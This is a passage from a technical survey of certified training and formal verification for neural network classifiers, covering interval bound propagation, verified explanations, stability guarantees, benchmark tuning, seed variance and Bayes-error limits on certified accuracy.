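| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| PGD | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| IBP | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Adding IBP to the gradient penalty removed 91% of the worst-group errors on Decoy-MNIST, 37% on Plant and 13% on ISIC. The two parts complement each other on Decoy-MNIST, where half of each image is irrelevant. The gradient penalty made the gradient tiny on the patch but also shrank it on the digit. IBP made the digit matter much more than the patch, but the network still responded to the patch.

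The IBP version uses certified training, but these results are ordinary accuracies. The same bounds could certify for individual images that no change of up to r in the marked features alters the prediction. Heo and colleagues recommend IBP only for small networks. On the fourth data set, Salient-ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-18 with PGD instead.

### Features that settle a prediction

A feature-subset explanation is a set of input features that guarantees the prediction: as long as they keep their values, no change to the other features can alter it. For neural networks, researchers usually let the other features change only within a radius r. The full set of features always qualifies, so the aim is to find a set from which no feature can be dropped without losing this guarantee.

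Suppose the two-neuron network's decision is positive if f is at least 1.5, and the input is (1, 0.9). At r = 0.3, fixing x₂ is enough to guarantee the decision, because varying x₁ alone never takes f below 1.6. At r = 0.5, lowering x₁ to 0.5 reduces f to 1.4, so the explanation must include both features. The gradient at (1, 0.9) is (0, 2) regardless of r, and gives x₁ no importance.

The standard algorithm takes one feature at a time, lets it vary along with the features already freed, and runs a verifier. If the verifier proves that the prediction can't change, the feature stays free. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the algorithm adds the feature to the explanation. Explaining the prediction for a photograph can take hundreds of these checks, and each is an NP-hard problem.

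De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, speed this up in three ways. Their algorithm, FaVeX:

- tests features in large batches, halves a batch when the proof fails, and switches to single features once even a batch of one fails
- reuses the way the verifier divided up the previous problem
- starts each search for a counterexample from the nearest miss of the previous search and varies only the new features.

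On a network with 100 ReLUs that classifies traffic signs, batch testing alone took 477 seconds per image. Reusing the divisions reduced this to 275 seconds, the faster counterexample search to 55, and the switch to single features to 30. The gains were much smaller on large networks, where reusing the divisions didn't help.

Timeouts are a bigger problem on large networks. For a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, even FaVeX took four hours per image to compute a standard explanation. These explanations contained an average of 452 of the 784 pixels, all included because their checks timed out. De Palma and colleagues therefore put features that time out in a separate "unknown" group and let them vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. With this change, explanations took 74 minutes and contained 457 pixels on average, 207 of which came with a counterexample.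 All these figures are averages over only three images.

The large networks came from earlier work on certified training, which makes such proofs easier. But training for robustness in the whole box also works against this kind of explanation, because if a prediction is certified when every feature varies, the empty set already explains it. The digit classifier was trained at r = 0.2, and the explanations use r = 0.25. De Palma and colleagues suggest that future work design training methods specifically for verified explanations.

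### How often extra features change the prediction

Another test is to show the network only the features that an explanation selects and hide the rest. If the selection is good, revealing a few more features should not change the prediction. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a selection that fails this test. LIME, a common explanation method, selected parts of a photograph from which the network recognised a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

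An explanation is hard-stable at k if adding up to k features never changes the prediction. Its soft stability at k is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. Suppose an explanation selects 49 of an image's 196 patches. There are about 530,000 ways to add up to three of the other 147. If adding one patch always flips the prediction and no other patch affects it, about 2% of these additions contain that patch. The soft stability at k = 3 is then about 98%, although the explanation isn't hard-stable even at k = 1.

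Jin and colleagues estimate this share by sampling permitted additions uniformly at random and counting how many preserve the prediction. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 samples give an estimate within five percentage points of the true share with 95% probability. This sample size doesn't depend on the size of the image or the network, and the method requires only the network's predictions.

The guarantee is probabilistic both because it concerns a share of the additions and because that share is estimated from a sample. The sampling test for hard stability has the same limits. If 59 random additions all preserve the prediction, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of all additions change it. In the example above, the explanation would pass this test about 30% of the time. Neither the guarantee nor the test provides a certificate in the sense used here.

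An earlier method, MuS, gives hard guarantees by averaging predictions over copies of the input in which each feature is kept with probability λ. Its certificates cover at most 1/(2λ) added features, so certifying even two requires lowering λ to 0.25, which reduces accuracy considerably. Certifying soft stability by sampling does not require smoothing, but Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often improved soft stability with little loss of accuracy. The improvement was clearest for ResNets. In theory, smoothing multiplies the gap between their lower bound on stability and 100% by λ, so at λ = 0.5 a bound of 80% becomes 90%.

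Certified training could in principle provide hard stability without smoothing. Hidden features are set to zero and revealed features keep their original values, so a box that spans both values for every unselected feature contains every input that revealing more features could produce. An IBP certificate for this box would prove stability for any number of added features. Because the box is large, an ordinary network would almost certainly fail the check, so the bound would have to be part of the training loss. Jin and colleagues mention training for stability only as a future direction.

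## Why certified figures fall below measured ones

A certified figure can be low because the network is fragile. It can also be low because the verifier failed to prove something true, or because training gave up accuracy to make proofs possible. Three differences help to separate these causes:

- The proof gap is the attacked figure minus the certified figure of the same network. It covers the inputs on which neither the attack nor the verifier succeeded.
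- The training gap is the attacked figure of the best adversarially trained network minus the certified figure of the best network trained for certificates.
- The accuracy gap is the clean accuracy of an ordinary network minus that of a network trained for certificates.

The table gives one example per property, in percentage points. A dash means that the experiments in the earlier sections gave no comparable pair of figures.

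| Property and test | Proof gap | Training gap | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust labels, CIFAR-10, r = 2/255 | 67.7 − 64.4 = 3.3 | 72.4 − 64.4 = 8.0 | 91.3 − 78.8 = 12.5 |
| Local fairness, Income | – | – | 82.0 − 77.1 = 4.9 |
| Low confidence (AUC), CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, r = 0.01 | 54.7 − 54.2 = 0.5 | 74.5 − 54.2 = 20.3 | 90.1 − 90.1 = 0 |
| Calibration | – | – | – |
| Gradient explanations, PneumoniaMNIST | – | – | about 3 |

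The robustness figures come from CTBENCH, where Mao and colleagues trained and tested all the methods under the same conditions. The proof gap of 3.3 points is the 328 of 10,000 test images whose labels the attack could not change but the verifier could not certify within 1,000 seconds each. The training gap may overstate how much robustness is lost by training a network to be provable, because the adversarially trained network's true worst-case accuracy is unknown and may be below 72.4%.

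All three gaps depend on the data and the radius. On MNIST at r = 0.1, each is below half a point. On CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, the proof gap is 0.6 points, the training gap is 7.1 and the accuracy gap is 37.0.

The other rows need more caution. The Folktables fairness figures are all interval bounds, so they cannot show a proof gap. GOOD100 kept its accuracy but lost 14.3 points of clean AUC. The training gap in that row depends on ACET, whose results under attack varied widely between training runs. For calibration, the attacks moved inputs within a box, while the certificates covered inputs within a Euclidean distance.

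### Why intervals widen with width and depth

Mao and colleagues study how IBP training works by analysing networks without activation functions, where every step is a matrix multiplication. With two layers, the tightest box around the true outputs has half-widths |W₂W₁|r, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|r. IBP's half-widths can be larger because paths from an input to an output through different hidden neurons can have opposite signs, and IBP loses the cancellation between them, as described in the first section.

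IBP is therefore exact if, for each pair of input and output, all paths between them have the same sign. This condition restricts what the network can compute. If pointed ears raise the scores of both "cat" and "fox", and all the weights involved are nonzero, then any other feature that raises "cat" must also raise "fox" for IBP to stay exact. With d inputs and d outputs, the designer can choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs freely, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10. Setting some weights to zero can avoid this restriction, but it removes those connections from the network.

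Random starting weights are far from meeting this condition. When d contributions have random signs, their sum grows only with the square root of d, while the sum of their sizes grows with d. The expected ratio of the two half-widths is about √(π/2d), or 0.056 for a hidden layer of 500 neurons. Adding layers lowers the ratio further, and with six layers of that width it is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Scaling the weights doesn't help, because it changes both boxes by the same factor.

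Narrow layers cause a different problem. Suppose a network compresses its input into k numbers and then reconstructs it. If the data vary in only k directions, the network can reconstruct every data point perfectly. But for k = 100 and a very large input space, the IBP box is about 64 times as wide as the input box, and even the tightest possible box is about 8 times as wide.

IBP training pushes the weights towards the sign condition. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained at the largest radii reached a tightness of 0.98, but with much lower clean accuracy. In further experiments, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers, while widening the network up to 16 times kept improving it, with diminishing returns. On test images, doubling the width usually raised certified accuracy by up to about one percentage point, though it slightly lowered it for plain IBP at 8/255.

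### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Loose bounds may not be the whole problem, since CROWN-IBP trains with a tighter relaxation and still had mixed results on CIFAR-10. According to Mao and colleagues, *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2022) attributes such results to loss surfaces that are discontinuous and overly sensitive to the weights.

Under a common linear relaxation, a tiny weight update can make a bound jump. The relaxation bounds ReLU(d) from below by the line d if d's interval reaches further above zero than below, and by zero otherwise. For the interval [−0.200, 0.201], the lower line is d, so the neuron's lower bound is −0.2. If a tiny weight update shifts the interval to [−0.201, 0.200], the lower line becomes zero and the bound jumps to 0. Gradient descent can't account for such a jump. IBP bounds the same neuron between 0 and about 0.2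 both before and after the update.

A bound that is better for checking a finished network can be worse for training one. This is a reason to use a simple bound during training and a strong verifier afterwards.

### When a constant network satisfies the bound

Some of the accuracy gap comes from what the training loss penalizes. The certified loss for robustness includes the true label, so a network with constant output can't achieve a low loss. On CIFAR-10, such a network has a certified accuracy of 10% and a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. The fairness and gradient penalties don't include the label, so a constant network reduces both to zero, and only the ordinary loss keeps the output from becoming constant.

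Loose bounds can push training toward the constant solution. Suppose a classifier for two equally common classes has an ordinary loss of 0.45 and a true fairness violation of 0.1, but IBP bounds the violation by 0.5. With a penalty weight of 0.5, its total loss is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. A network that gives everyone a probability of 50% has a lower total, because its ordinary loss is 0.69 and it has no penalty. With an exact bound, the first classifier's total would be 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, which is lower than the constant network's 0.69.

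The accuracy gap for fairness depends on the penalty and its weight. F-IBP lost the 4.9 points shown in the table, while U-DIF lost 9.5 points on the same data but gave a tighter bound.

### Training on less than the full bound

The most successful remedies for robustness give up the provable bound during training. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, first runs PGD to find an input x* in the box with a high loss. It then applies IBP only to a small box around x*:

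L = ℓ(ẑ), with ẑ computed over the box of half-width τr around x*.

SABR is ordinary IBP training at τ = 1 and PGD training at τ = 0. In CTBENCH, the best setting for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was a training radius of 3/255 and τ = 0.1, so IBP covered changes of only 0.3/255. An image has 3,072 colour values, so the small box fills 0.1³⁰⁷² of the volume of the full one. SABR relies on the assumption that if the network behaves well around the worst point PGD can find, it probably behaves well elsewhere in the full box.

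MTL-IBP mixes two losses instead:

L = (1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP.

The best α, the weight on the IBP bound, was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. If the attack finds a loss of 0.8 and the IBP bound is 20, the mixed loss at α = 0.01 is 0.99. The true worst-case loss could be anywhere between 0.8 and 20, so the mixed loss is not a guaranteed upper bound on it. SABR and MTL-IBP are therefore not certified training in the sense used here, although researchers usually count them as certified training. Their certificates come entirely from the verifier that checks the finished network.

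The table shows how much these methods depend on that verifier. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by complete verifier | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

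MTL-IBP gains 11 points of clean accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy over plain IBP, but interval bounds alone can certify almost none of its predictions. Checking the test set took about 75 hours for the MTL-IBP network and 36 hours for the IBP network. Swapping one complete verifier for another makes little difference, as two of them disagreed on only 15 of the same 10,000 images.

At 8/255 the benefit is smaller. MTL-IBP raises clean accuracy from 48.51% to 54.28%, but certified accuracy only from 35.28% to 35.41%. Training at this radius needs a larger α, which brings back much of the constraint on the weights.

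The certified training methods for fairness, uncertainty and explanations in the earlier sections use neither SABR nor MTL-IBP. GOOD and ProoD are older than both, and F-IBP and gradient-certified training also apply plain IBP to the full box. GOOD80 comes closest, since it applies the box loss only to the outliers with the lowest loss. A SABR-style version of F-IBP could search for the similar person with the most different output and bound a small box around that person. It would then need a strong verifier for differences in probability. This is harder for gradients because the existing certificates use the same interval bounds as the training, and those bounds would probably prove little about a network trained on less than the full bound.

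### How tuning moves the gaps

The measured gaps depend on how carefully researchers tuned each method. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues retuned older methods and corrected a flaw in how several implementations normalised data inside the network. Plain IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose from a published 52.85% to 55.99%. On MNIST at r = 0.3, it rose from a published 93.10% to 93.18% with the old settings in the new code, and to 93.80% after tuning. IBP's certified error there had been 8% higher than the best method's, and was 2.5% higher after retuning.

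Kaulen and colleagues argue that a single result is misleading, even when well tuned, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They therefore looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of settings at which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. For each method and data set, they ran an automated search three times, with 100 trials each. The search compared settings using quick, incomplete verification, and a complete verifier then checked a selection of the best ones.

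These fronts beat almost all earlier results. At 2/255, SABR gained more than one point in both clean and certified accuracy, and CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy over its best published results. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, MTL-IBP gained about two points in both. SABR was generally better when clean accuracy had priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did. At 8/255, plain IBP was still among the best methods when clean accuracy had priority. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

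They also found an error that inflates certified figures. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they report results for, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to stay comparable. When they chose settings on separate images instead, every front on CIFAR-10 was worse. So although published certified figures underestimate what the methods can achieve, they overestimate how well the reported networks would do on new images.

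### How much depends on the random seed

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and data order. All had close to 99.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At r = 0.007, a verifier certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On the task of detecting frost in photographs of the Martian surface, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

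The MNIST differences come from the networks, not from the choice of images. Networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966 at every radius. On the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.311.

Le and Cao compare these deviations with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, which were at most 9.85 points, and call such improvements unconvincing. But they used ordinary training, with no loss term to make the networks easy to verify. Their MNIST radii are also in the range where certification goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, so small differences between networks have large effects.

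Networks trained for certificates vary much less. In CTBENCH, the standard deviation of certified accuracy over three seeds was between 0.03 and 0.68 points, far smaller than the training gap of 8.0 points at 2/255. But at 8/255, IBP averaged 34.99%, SABR 34.97% and MTL-IBP 35.23%, with standard deviations between 0.18 and 0.62 points, so three seeds are too few to rank them.

### When certified training wins under attack

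The training gap can even be negative. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) compared IBP with PGD training with ten attack steps per image, measuring accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks.

| Data and radius | PGD training, attacked | IBP training, attacked | IBP training, certified by IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
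| CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 | 40.14% | 29.43% | 29.02% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 16/255 | 21.13% | 21.72% | 21.62% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 24/255 | 15.14% | 16.73% | 16.56% |
| CIFAR-100, r = 24/255 | 6.15% | 3.78% | 3.67% |

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 24/255, IBP-trained networks have a higher certified accuracy than PGD-trained networks have under attack. Their lead at 16/255 is within the margin of error. All the networks are wrong most of the time at these very large radii. The advantage disappears on CIFAR-100, and De Palma and colleagues suggest that the larger number of classes makes the trade-off less favourable.

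Interval bounds can also improve faster forms of adversarial training. Training with a one-step attack is fast, but the network can suddenly lose nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks while still resisting the one used in training. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, is associated with networks that are far from linear within the box. N-FGSM, a one-step method, had an attacked accuracy of 0.23% on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, and adding a simple penalty called ForwAbs raised it to 14.39%. ForwAbs starts with the box's widths and multiplies them by |W| at each layer, ignoring the ReLUs. This takes only one extra pass through the network.

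These networks were tuned for accuracy under attack, and most had no useful certificates. With ForwAbs at 24/255, IBP could certify only 0.46% of the images. A modest limit on the size of the boxes seems to help the network resist attacks even when the boxes are still far too large for a proof.

### How much of the loss is unavoidable

No classifier can be right about every input if the classes overlap. The lowest error any classifier can reach is the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness raises this minimum, because each input's label must also hold for its neighbours.

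The floor can rise even when the classes don't overlap. Suppose one class is spread evenly over [0, 1] and the other over [1, 2], so a cut-off at 1 is always right. With r = 0.1, every input between 0.9 and 1.1 has a neighbour on the other side of the cut-off, so 10% of the inputs can't be robust. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because two inputs from different classes can both be robust only if their boxes don't overlap. They must therefore be more than 0.2 apart, so no classifier can avoid having non-robust inputs across at least 0.2 of the range.

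Zhang and Sun prove that when labels are uncertain, the lowest possible robust error is at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error, where K is the number of classes. This result uses a strict definition of robustness under which an image that could be a cat or a dog never counts as robust. The usual test only compares predictions with the recorded label, so certified accuracy on that test can exceed the maximum this result implies. Zhang and Sun therefore derive a second limit for the usual test, which also depends on how the data are distributed.

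Zhang and Sun give an upper limit of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 and compare it with 62.84%, SABR's published result at 2/255. If the limit is right, training methods are already close to it. However, in CTBENCH, the best adversarially trained network kept 72.42% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. If no network can exceed 67.49% at that radius, AutoAttack must have missed a successful change to about 5% of the images. That is possible, but the limit may also be wrong, because it relies on an estimate, made from a finite sample, of how images are distributed over thousands of dimensions.

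Other evidence is compatible with a limit in the data, as some images may be too ambiguous to certify. In CTBENCH, 5,206 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images had no certificate at 8/255 from any of six training methods. If the methods had failed independently, the expected number would be 766. But all six methods use IBP and the same architecture, so they could also share a weakness.

A limit in the data could account for part of the accuracy gap, since clean accuracy doesn't require neighbours to share a label. It can't explain the proof gap, which compares two measurements of one network, or the training gap, because it applies equally to adversarially trained networks. At 2/255, better tuning raised plain IBP's certified accuracy by about three points and mixed losses added another eight, so much of the earlier shortfall was avoidable. At 8/255, neither has helped much, and it is unclear whether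 the obstacle is the data or the reliance on IBP.

A weaker robustness requirement would reduce the lower bound on error. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers networks that need to be right only with high probability within the box. Their unavoidable error is at least the Bayes error for full robustness in a much smaller box.

### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

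Verification time is also a practical limit. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged, while the total time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. They recommend designing training methods for fast verification instead of extending time limits to certify a few more images.

The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues save time by giving up soundness. A quick test approves inputs, and calibration limits how often it approves one whose prediction an attacker has changed. The calibration images are unaltered, but an attacker may have altered the images in use. The method therefore adds random noise to the inputs, which limits how far an attacker can shift the probability of a wrong approval, and calibrates to a stricter target. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and an attack radius of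 0.14, the simplest version must keep wrong approvals below about 2.7% on the noisy calibration images to guarantee at most 5% under attack.

The quick test can also serve as a filter, so that only the inputs it rejects go through full randomised smoothing. On ImageNet, this combination approved 72.4% of images and ran the network an average of 829 times per image, while smoothing alone approved 70.1% with 2,000 runs per image. The extra approvals have only the average guarantee.
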